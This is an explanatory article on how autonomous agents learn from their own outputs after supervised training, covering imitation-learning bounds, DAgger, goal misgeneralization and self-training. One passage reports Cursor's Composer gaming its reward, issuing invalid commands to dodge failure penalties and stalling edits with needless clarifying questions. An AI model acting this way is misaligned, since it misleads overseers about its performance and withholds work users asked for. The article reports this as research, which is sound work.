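# Supervised-then-unsupervised learning in autonomous agents: when an agent can learn from its own outputs

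## The two stages and the kinds of output an agent can learn from

Supervised-then-unsupervised learning trains an autonomous agent in two stages. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and picks actions that change them. In the supervised stage, developers train it on examples paired with answers or actions they know to be correct. In the autonomous stage, it keeps learning as it acts, but nobody gives it correct answers. It learns instead from material that it produced itself or that exists only because of something it did.

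Learning from an agent's own outputs is attractive mostly because of cost. An expert has to make each correct example, while a working agent produces records all day at almost no cost. How much the agent can safely learn from those records depends on where their information came from, which is easy to lose track of when everything is in the same log file.

The running example is a travel-booking agent. An agency records each customer's request, the searches its experienced clerks run, the fares they see, and the tickets they buy. In the supervised stage, developers train a program to pick what the clerk picked at each step. The agency then lets the program handle requests by itself, and a training process periodically updates it on records of its own bookings that no clerk has reviewed.

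### Policy, demonstrator and world model

An agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in a given situation. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The policy uses probabilities because a sensible clerk might choose either of two equally good hotels. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, let the policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations, not just the latest state. That suits the travel case, where something the customer mentioned four messages ago may determine which flight is right.

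The demonstrator is the person or system whose actions count as correct in the supervised stage, here the clerks. In the simplest version, the developers collect pairs of a situation sᵢ and the clerk's action aᵢ. They then adjust the program's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, to maximize the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). They aim to make the clerks' recorded choices as probable as possible under the program's policy, π. An action counts as correct only because a clerk took it, so if the clerks habitually overlook a cheaper airport, overlooking it is correct for the purposes of training.

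A world model is the agent's learned predictor, p(s′ | s, a), of the next state s′ given the current state s and an action a. The policy chooses the action. A travel agent's world model might predict that a seat held without payment will be gone in twenty minutes. Oh points out that some researchers also use the term more loosely, for any predictive regularities in a large network, but only the explicit predictor matters for what follows. An agent can also lack a world model. Cohen and colleagues remark that a program that only imitates does not need to learn how its environment works.

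Here, "unsupervised" means only that the agent receives no correct answers. In textbooks it usually means finding structure in unlabelled data, such as sorting customers into groups. An unsupervised agent may still get a response from its environment, possibly including a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. A reward gives the agent much less information than a correct answer. If the customer cancels, the agent has some evidence that the booking was poor, but it still does not know which of the other forty flights a clerk would have bought.

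The autonomous stage can therefore begin before release. Many developers let a model practise in simulated environments and score it by results. These exercises don't include the correct actions, so they belong to the autonomous stage as defined here.

### What one booking leaves behind

Suppose a customer writes that she has a meeting in Lisbon on Thursday. The agent reads the fare conditions, buys a ticket for the 7 a.m. flight and gets a confirmation from the airline. An hour later the customer asks to change the flight. This episode can yield five kinds of training material. For each, it is useful to ask whether the record would have been different if the facts had been different but the agent had been the same.

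During the supervised stage, clerks marked fare conditions "refundable" or "not refundable". Now the agent marks them. If its mark goes into later training as though a clerk had made it, the mark is a pseudo-label, meaning the model's own guess used as if it were the right answer. Because the text itself came from an airline, the example can still teach the agent something about how airlines word their conditions. But it provides no outside evidence about whether this ticket is refundable, because a wrong guess would have produced a record that looks just the same.

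The purchase is an action. A training process could add it to the file of expert sessions, so that the next update treats "Thursday meeting in Lisbon, 7 a.m. flight" as something a clerk did. The agent would again be supplying its own training data, since the added record is a sample from the policy being trained. Unlike labels, actions change the agent's surroundings. The customer now holds a ticket, and her next message will be about it. The agent's purchase can also be misread as evidence about the customer, because clerks who bought the early flight often did so based on something they knew about the customer.

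The airline's confirmation and the customer's complaint come from the environment. A record of the situation, the agent's action and the environment's response is called an observed transition, and the response does not depend on what the agent expected. If the flight had been full, the record would show a refusal. But the agent's choices determine which responses it can observe. Nobody learns how the customer would have reacted to the 10 a.m. flight, which the agent didn't book, and an agent that never books trains collects no transitions about trains. If there is a reward, it also depends on the rule someone at the agency wrote to turn "customer asked for a change" into a number.

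The agent could also practise on trips that never took place. Oh uses "trajectory" for a sequence of transitions in the real environment and "rollout" for one that a world model generates. An imagined rollout starts from a real observation, which the model compresses into an internal state. The policy then picks an action and the world model samples the next state, and this repeats for as many steps as the developers want, without any contact with the airline or the customer. Everything after the starting observation comes from the agent. The world model was shaped by data from the real world, but running more rollouts adds no new information from it. Rollouts do let the agent work out consequences of what it has already learned, and it can rehearse rebooking a stranded passenger without buying a ticket. But if the world model is wrong about how strikes affect connections, the rollouts will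 contain the same error, however many the agent runs.

Finally, the agent may judge its own work by rereading the session and marking the booking as good. By default, this information comes from the agent too, but a lot depends on what the check examines. Rereading the agent's own summary adds no outside information, but comparing the dates with the airline's booking record does, even if the same model makes the comparison.

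Commercial systems already have such a judging step. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called outcomes, in which a developer describes success and a separate grader compares the agent's output with that description. The grader works in its own context window (the text available to a model at a given moment), so the agent's reasoning does not influence it. Anthropic reports gains in task success of up to ten points over a standard prompting loop. In this product, the agent uses the verdict to make another attempt at the same job. Training the agent on the verdict would be riskier, because a mistaken verdict would then affect later jobs too. The separate context window removes one source of bias, but it presumably does little about errors that the grader and agent share.

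### Why developers keep training and deployment apart

Most machine learning avoids these questions because developers train a model, test it on examples it has not seen, and release it without further changes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, written in January 2026, gives several reasons for freezing the weights of a released language model. Training on something new tends to overwrite what the network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hostile users could push a model that learned from every conversation towards racism, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erode its original training. The article also reports the computer scientist Yejin Choi's remark that students learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin", and it adds that earlier safety tests may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning.

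These are good reasons, but the practice also rests on the standard supervised learning assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same source and none affects the next. A program that sorts photographs fits this assumption well enough. If it calls a cat a dog, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph, and a test on held-out photographs is a fair guide to later performance.

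Cohen and colleagues begin with the case where this fails. They write that when a program's outputs change what it will later observe, the outputs are usually called actions, and the deployment phase "could lose all resemblance to the training phase". Suppose the booking agent allows forty minutes for a connection where the clerks would have allowed ninety, and the customer misses the second flight. The agent now has to help a traveller stranded at eleven at night, a situation that hardly appears in the expert sessions because the clerks seldom caused it. This difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now meets is called distribution shift. Here the agent's own action caused the shift, and one such error can lead to others.

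Freezing the weights does not help with this. A frozen agent stays the same while the situations it faces drift away from the ones its developers tested, so the test results become outdated. Cohen and colleagues say that separating the two phases assumes away the possibility of a large shift. The agent they propose never finishes training. It can always ask the demonstrator what to do, but it asks less and less often.

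A good enough simulation can close the gap beforehand in some environments, but not all. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a program that imitates a sales representative writing to potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would anticipate everything clients need. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a code editor company, describe a similar problem in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They write that coding is comparatively easy to simulate, but even there the computer is much easier to reproduce than the person using it, so they trained on real users.

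### What agents update in 2026

Continual learning in agents means that an agent changes in lasting ways while it is in use. It comes in degrees and need not involve the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent into its model, context, tools and architecture, and treats each as something that experience can change. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) has a similar list: model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the agent carries out the steps of a job). A self-evolving agent is one that changes any of these from experience. The booking agent could adjust its weights after a bad week. It could also save a note that one airline rejects hyphenated surnames, write a small program to compare baggage fees, or start checking visa rules before it searches for flights. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*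 that an agent can get better at its job in such ways without a new model.

Transformer reported in January that the weights of the leading language models stay fixed after release. When Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to remember a user, it is reading stored notes. Much of the visible work in 2026 has been on those notes. In May Anthropic introduced a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and memory, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memory accordingly. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first.

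Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. Dreaming addresses this problem, which writing more notes does not solve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that in Anthropic's experiments, a set-up that wrote 413 notes did worse than one that wrote nine. According to the outlet, Anthropic uses "agent memory" only for what the model keeps from experience between sessions. The term excludes changes to weights, anything picked up within a single conversation, and the summaries a model writes to carry on when its context window fills up.

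Where a lesson is stored doesn't determine where it came from. The note about hyphenated surnames is sound if the airline's website did refuse one, but a note that only records the agent's guess is a pseudo-label written in English. The source of a lesson matters more the longer an agent runs, and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely. Other companies change several parts of an agent at once. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Microsoft's Foundry platform uses records of agents at work, together with expert annotations and evaluations, to propose and rank changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. The optimizer was still in preview in November. Foundry's loop is not wholly autonomous in the sense used here, because experts still supply some of the information through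 their annotations.

Cursor does change its models' weights. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab on which suggestions users accept and which they reject, from a stream of more than 400 million requests a day. They call the approach unusual because most providers train on fixed datasets. By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and a training run adjusts all the weights. The engineers then test the new version for regressions and release it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, so the learning happens from one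 version to the next. Keeping the cycle short means that the data for each update comes from the model under training, or very nearly. Older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the measures are probably close to what the training rewarded.

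Of the five kinds of output, Composer learns from the observed results of its actions, which come from real people. But rules written by Cursor turn those results into rewards, and Composer learned to exploit gaps in the rules. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have kept falling if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward.

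## Why correct examples give no guarantee once the agent acts alone

Supervised learning guarantees that if the agency has recorded enough sessions, a program that reproduces the clerks' choices in all of them will very probably agree with the clerks in most new sessions. But this guarantee covers only new sessions that clerks conduct, not those the program runs itself.

### What the supervised stage guarantees

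Suppose the developers choose among a finite set Π of candidate policies, and write |Π| for their number. They have n recorded sessions, each an independent draw from the same source. To keep things simple, suppose also that the clerks always do the same thing in the same situation, and that one candidate matches them exactly. Training picks a candidate that agrees with every recorded action. Let ε be the share of actions on which this candidate would differ from the clerks in new sessions run by clerks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

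ε ≤ log(|Π| / δ) / n.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) starts from this bound, up to a constant factor. If a candidate's error rate is above ε, it disagrees with the clerk at least once in a given session with probability greater than ε. The chance that it matches the clerk in all n sessions is therefore below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |Π| such candidates, so the chance that any of them matches the clerk in all n sessions is at most |Π|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

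Doubling the number of sessions, n, halves the bound. |Π| is the number of candidates, which measures how flexible the program is. More candidates make it more likely that a bad one fits the records by luck, but the numerator contains only the logarithm of |Π|, so doubling the number of candidates adds just 0.69 to it. δ is the chance that the recorded sessions were a misleading sample. With a million candidates and δ at 1%, the developers need 1,842 sessions to bring the error rate down to 1%.

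In this form, the formula is impractical for neural networks. For a small network with a million 32-bit weights, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 22 million, so the developers would need over two billion sessions. Finer measures of flexibility give more sensible numbers, but they still assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

### Mistakes change what the agent meets next

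Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out what happens when the agent's own actions make that assumption fail. Let εₜ be the chance that the agent would err at step t of a session that a clerk has run up to that point, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps. Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what a clerk would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation it trained on. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that mistake, the examples may not help, and in the worst case the agent gets every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes. A first mistake at step t therefore adds at most εₜ × T to the expected number of mistakes. The εₜ add up to Tε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε.

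If an agent errs on 1% of actions, the bound for a 100-step session is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing without a mistake, or about 37%, so nearly two sessions in three contain at least one. How those sessions turn out depends on what the agent does after its first mistake.

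The bound is pessimistic for these numbers, but mistakes can still grow quadratically with the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes. The program would make one if it always saw the correct previous item.

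The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which is still the standard remedy. The learner first trains on the demonstrator's sessions. It then acts, and the demonstrator marks the right action for each situation it reached. The developers add these marked situations to the existing examples, retrain on the full set, and repeat. They keep whichever version did best on a validation test. In the travel case, a clerk would go through the sessions where the program stranded somebody at eleven at night and write down what to do at that point.

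Hybrid sessions, in which the agent acts for the first t steps and a clerk handles the rest, show why this helps. Lengthening the agent's part by one step changes who acts at that step only. The change adds to the total cost only if the two would act differently there, and then by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add if a clerk handles everything afterwards. Going from a session run wholly by a clerk to one run wholly by the agent takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations that the agent itself reaches. If a clerk can correct any single mistake at a cost of one, the bound for the example falls from 100 to 1, ignoring a constant that DAgger's full guarantee adds.

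That result has two caveats. First, no clerk can repair some mistakes, such as missing the last flight before a wedding. For these, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. Second, the two values of ε measure errors on different sessions. A program may reach 1% error on clerks' tidy sessions and do much worse on the messy ones it creates, even after seeing the right answers.

The experiments show that adding demonstrations can do little to help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track floating in space while a simple program learned to steer from the screen image. Adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a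 planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner had no examples of what to do once it was pressed up against one, and it often stayed there.

DAgger lets a learner benefit from situations that its own actions produced, but a demonstrator supplies the correct action for each one, and the autonomous stage has no demonstrator. DAgger also needs many fresh attempts. Cohen and colleagues point out that all earlier formal work on imitation assumed environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

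### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

For over a decade, many researchers took the T² result to mean that learning from recorded demonstrations alone was inherently worse than learning with a demonstrator on call. Foster and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic. The older analysis averages errors over steps, then multiplies by the number of steps. An average error of 1% per step could mean one error in every 100-step session, and the analysis has to allow for that. Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of sessions in which the agent and the clerk would disagree at least once. This share is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two sessions are identical up to the first disagreement. The clerks' recorded sessions are therefore a fair guide to how often the agent will have a session in which it does something a clerk wouldn't.

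If the total reward in a session lies between 0 and R, and training maximizes the log-probability of the recorded actions, the agent's expected shortfall is at most 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n. This bound depends on the length of the session only through R. With a million candidates, 1,842 sessions and one point of reward for each of 100 steps, it is about 8 points. That is not a strong guarantee, but the older argument gave a bound of 100. Language models use the same training objective, so the result applies to a widely used method.

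This result requires several conditions, and the travel agency would struggle to meet some of them. At least one candidate policy must match the demonstrator. If the clerks respond to a customer's tone of voice and the records contain only text, no policy based on the records can match them, and under the usual measure of that mismatch the dependence on session length returns. The policy must also use the same weights at every step, as most modern networks do. The strong form of the result also requires a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the demonstrator varies, the error falls only with the square root of n, and in the worst case the number of sessions needed again grows with T², even if the learner can consult the demonstrator during learning.

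In experiments, longer sessions made no real difference to the errors made by a simulated walking figure or a program playing the Atari game BeamRider. Errors did grow with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings required a more complicated policy. In all of these tests, the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator. This ensured that a matching policy existed, which can't be ensured when the demonstrator is a human clerk.

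The theorem makes leaving the path rare, but no less harmful. An agent that handles ten thousand sessions will still leave the path in some of them, and the examples will be no more help there than before.

Counting exact agreement also makes sense only when actions come from a list, such as the tickets a clerk can buy. No learner reproduces a steering angle to the last decimal. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow far faster than T² when actions are continuous. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the system is so stable that the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast. In some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with T. An error that grows by 10% a step,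 for example, is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other system. The recorded data do not show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable when left alone, but it would imitate either demonstrator poorly. Any policy that imitates well destabilizes one of the two systems, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, random inputs and no input both started out worse than the trained policies but ended up better than all of them.

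This is a worst case, and there are ways around it. Robotics engineers often have a policy output several actions before taking its next observation (action chunking), or use diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Both did better in the simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent the exponential growth, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies further. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth in every case. The walking figure in Foster's tests also had continuous actions and showed no such problem, so the theorem doesn't mean that every robot will have it.

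### Two rules can fit every example

More or better-placed examples could reduce the errors discussed so far, but more examples of the same kind would not fix the next problem. Suppose every customer in the agency's records was flying to a morning meeting, and the flight the clerks bought to get there in time was always the first of the day. "Buy a flight that arrives in time" and "buy the first flight of the day" both fit every session, so an agent that learned either rule would pass the supervised test with no errors. If a customer then writes that she has a dinner at eight, an agent that learned the second rule will book her on a flight at six in the morning.

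The general explanation in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is that two settings of a network's weights can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the learning method's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some rules before others. The paper uses the term goal misgeneralization only for cases where the agent stays competent in the new situation but works towards the wrong goal. Such an agent can do much more damage than one that breaks down, which tends to get stuck or act at random.

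The best-known demonstration is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent had no demonstrator, but its feedback was correct throughout, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall, they made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. It seems to have learned to move right.

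A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), measured the failure. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, the agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character running right will often touch the coin by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage may only reflect practice at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging if the developers know to vary the coin's position. At the travel agency, somebody would have to notice that all the recorded meetings were in the morning, and any set of records contains many other regularities of this sort.

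Correct worked examples can mislead a model in the same way, even without reinforcement. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. It did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only when necessary and with always asking something first.

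Much of the newer work is about when this will happen. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider the fraction α of training situations in which the intended goal and the wrong goal require different behaviour. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those situations, and so at most α on average across training. Real training only gets within some tolerance of the best possible score. If α is smaller than that tolerance, the wrong policy is good enough, and training may well stop there. After release, situations in which the two goals require different behaviour may be common, and the loss is then large.

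One proposed remedy is to train on situations chosen by an adversary that picks those where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. A policy that does nearly as well as possible against this adversary stays near-optimal under every mix of the available situations. The proof assumes that developers can generate the situations that expose the policy's failures and that the reward is correct in them. In experiments, existing adversarial methods produced more robust policies than ordinary training but did not always find one that does nearly as well as possible against the adversary.

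Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether one can predict what an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents, some in one stage and some in two, to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it went for. Training had not determined these choices, but they were far from random. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second.

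In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. There is probably no simple rule for which features an agent will follow.

None of this shows how often goal misgeneralization occurs in practice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma, but it establishes only that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce such misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail. The theory does show that a perfect score on the training examples cannot rule out goal misgeneralization.

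Continued learning may not correct an agent's mistake before the damage is permanent. Shah and colleagues tested a similar case in a simulated forest, where the agent earned reward by chopping down trees and trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously and nobody reset the forest. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so it could not tell from experience whether the goal was to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. It became good at chopping and, in most copies of the forest, cut down everything. It learned restraint only after a long period of almost no reward. When the experimenters changed the rules so that a bare forest could not regrow, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not help.

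### An untried action can be irreversible

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single choice, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Unlike the forest agent, which had a history of chopping to learn from, this agent has no information about which is which.

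A better learning rule does not help. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and there are T steps. Let p be the probability that the agent picks the first action. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent's expected loss compared with the best choice is (1 − p)T. If it leads to Hell, the expected loss is pT. The larger of the two is at least T/2 for any p. The agent finds out which world it is in only by acting, when it is too late to use the information. Learning algorithms normally have guarantees because they can try everything and make up for early losses later, but this agent cannot recover from a wrong first action.

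A booking agent could face a version of this example. Suppose an airline opens a new system that lets agencies hold seats without paying. Using it freely might please customers for years, but it might also lead the airline to bar the agency permanently. The clerks' records contain no such holds because the system did not exist. Another action may be missing because the clerks knew it was dangerous, and the records do not distinguish between the two cases.

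If a clerk has already faced the exact choice an agent faces, the agent can copy the clerk. Sticking to demonstrated actions is also sensible while the agent stays in situations like the demonstrated ones. But compounding errors take it out of those situations, and a misgeneralized goal can lead it to treat a new situation as a familiar one. In either case, it may have to choose among actions it knows very little about, including waiting.

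Any guarantee therefore needs an additional assumption, and Plaut and colleagues classify existing guarantees by the assumption they add. Most theorists assume that the agent can recover from every error, either because somebody resets it periodically or it can always return to where it was. That assumption is reasonable for a video game but less so for surgery. Some get a similar effect by defining success relative to the best the agent could do from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it could do there would make any difference.

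Others assume prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or a policy that is known to be safe. The clerks' own policy presumably was safe, but the supervised stage gives the agent only an approximation of it, which is reliable in the situations the clerks used to meet. The remaining option is outside help. Plaut and colleagues let the agent consult a mentor before it acts in an unfamiliar situation.

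## Training on its own labels

In self-training, the booking agent uses its own labels for fare conditions as training examples. This is a simple case to start with because the labels don't change what the agent sees next. Even so, training on its own labels can make an agent much better or much worse.

### The self-training loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the standard procedure:

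1. Fit a classifier to the examples that people have labelled.
2. Use it to label examples that nobody has labelled.
3. Keep only the labels in which the classifier is most confident. These are the pseudo-labels.
4. Fit a new classifier to the correct labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no unlabelled examples remain or none passes the confidence test.

Confidence usually means the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen label and the next best. In step 4, the developers decide how much weight to give the pseudo-labels relative to the correct labels.

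Pseudo-labels add no outside evidence, so any improvement has to come from how the unlabelled fares group together. To use those groups, the learner has to assume something about how they relate to the labels. It usually assumes that examples in the same group mostly share a label, so the boundary between two classes should run through a region with few examples. Amini and colleagues cite work showing that unlabelled data helps only if the inputs and labels are related in some way like this.

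They also explain why step 3 keeps only some of the labels. A classifier that labelled everything at once and retrained on the result would not change if it were flexible enough to reproduce its own labels exactly, though a more rigid one could change.

### A gap that helps and a gap that misleads

Suppose each fare has a score from 0 to 10 for how strict its conditions are. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, with none in between. The learner averages the scores of the fares marked refundable, averages the scores of the rest, and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that it labels every fare in every round, and that there are so many fares that the clerks' few labels don't affect the averages.

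Suppose first that the true boundary lies in the gap, so that every fare in the lower group is refundable and no other fare is. The clerks have labelled one fare at 3.5 and one at 9.5, which puts the starting boundary at 6.5. The learner gets the fares between 6 and 6.5 wrong, which is 0.5 out of a total length of 8, or an error of 6.25%. The fares it marks refundable average 2.47 and the others average 8.25. The new boundary is therefore 5.36, which is inside the gap, so the error is zero after one round. Later rounds move the boundary to 5, where it stays. The learner corrected the fares between 6 and 6.5 without labels from the clerks because it assumes that fares form two groups, which is true here.

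Now suppose that the airlines refund every fare up to 8. The clerks have labelled fares at 6.4 and 8.8, so the boundary starts at 7.6 and the error is 5%. The fares marked refundable average 3.37 and the others 8.8, which moves the boundary to 6.09 and raises the error to 24%. After two more rounds the boundary is at 5 and the error is 25%. The unlabelled fares and the learner are the same as before, and the learner started with a lower error. Only the true boundary is different, and the unlabelled fares give no information about where it is.

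The learner's halfway rule caused some of the harm. Even if the clerks had labelled every fare correctly, the rule would have put the boundary at 6.33 and got 21% of fares wrong. A learner that accepted any boundary consistent with its labels would have stayed at 7.6. But it would also have stayed at 6.5 when the true boundary was in the gap, so it would have avoided the harm but missed the gain.

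### What the theorems require

Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, prove a version of this for inputs with many features. Each input is x = yXμ + σg, where y is the true label (+1 or −1), μ is the direction that separates the two classes, X is a positive random number that sets how far along that direction the example lies, and σg is Gaussian noise of strength σ. The classifier is a direction w that labels each input by the sign of wᵀx. It then refits to its own labels by least squares, with unlimited unlabelled data.

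If X can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no margin between the classes. Oymak and Gulcu take X to be the absolute value of a standard normal variable and show that the new direction is an exact multiple of the old one, w. The classifier therefore gives every input the same label as before, whatever confidence threshold it uses. Without a threshold, this happens because the inputs form a single Gaussian cloud with covariance matrix Σ. Averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, gives a vector that points along Σw. Least squares then multiplies this vector by Σ⁻¹, which gives a multiple of w.

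Self-training can help a great deal if X always stays above some margin γ. Let α be the correlation between the starting direction and μ. The theorem requires αγ to be large enough compared with the noise σ, so the gap must be wide and the starting classifier roughly right. For example, if the largest X is at most twice the smallest, αγ must exceed about 2.5σ. Above that level, the guaranteed alignment with μ after one round grows exponentially with (αγ/σ)².

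Regularization, which limits how closely the learner fits its labels, can help even without a gap. If training stops after a single step, the classifier is Σw instead of w. This tilts it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, which in this model is μ. The cotangent of the angle between the classifier and μ grows by a factor of 1 + 1/σ², which is 5 when σ is 0.5. The gain depends on the classes lying along that direction. Oymak and Gulcu also sketch a case where the inputs separate most widely along an axis unrelated to the classes, and there self-training finds the wrong groups.

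*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that self-training can get close to the best possible classifier. The result holds when the inputs form two round clouds of the same shape, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ and densest in the middle. If the starting classifier's error is below a certain constant, self-training on roughly d/ε² unlabelled examples, where d is the number of input features, very probably brings the error to within ε of the lowest that any classifier could achieve. The constant does not depend on ε, so a more accurate final classifier does not require more labelled examples.

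However, the constant in the proof is at most 0.16% for standard bell-shaped clouds, so the proof only covers starting classifiers that are already nearly perfect. The method probably works with much worse ones. The assumption about the clouds matters more, because it guarantees that the groups in the inputs match the classes. When the true boundary for fares was at 8, they did not match, and a low starting error did not help.

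### Confirmation bias and confidence thresholds

When a wrong pseudo-label enters the training set, retraining makes the classifier more confident in it, so the label passes the confidence test more easily in the next round. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network itself predicted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 correct labels had an error rate of 11.40%. Adding mixup, which trains the network on blends of two pictures and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence, reduced this to 7.16%.

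With only 500 correct labels, the error was 32.10% even with mixup. A training batch of 100 pictures then held about one correct label on average, and the pseudo-labels outweighed it. To counter this, Arazo and colleagues put a minimum number of correctly labelled pictures in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that the bias is worse when labels are scarce, and that better pseudo-labels help most at the start of training, when more of them are wrong. New inputs also helped in Oymak and Gulcu's simulations, where three rounds on new unlabelled examples did noticeably better than twenty rounds on the same ones.

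A confidence threshold is the most common defence. It works if the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, where its confidence is low. In Oymak and Gulcu's simulations, a suitable threshold improved accuracy. But a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that the classifier learned from a few labelled examples. According to *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023), a constant high threshold also rejects most of the pseudo-labels early in training, so the network may overfit the small labelled set.

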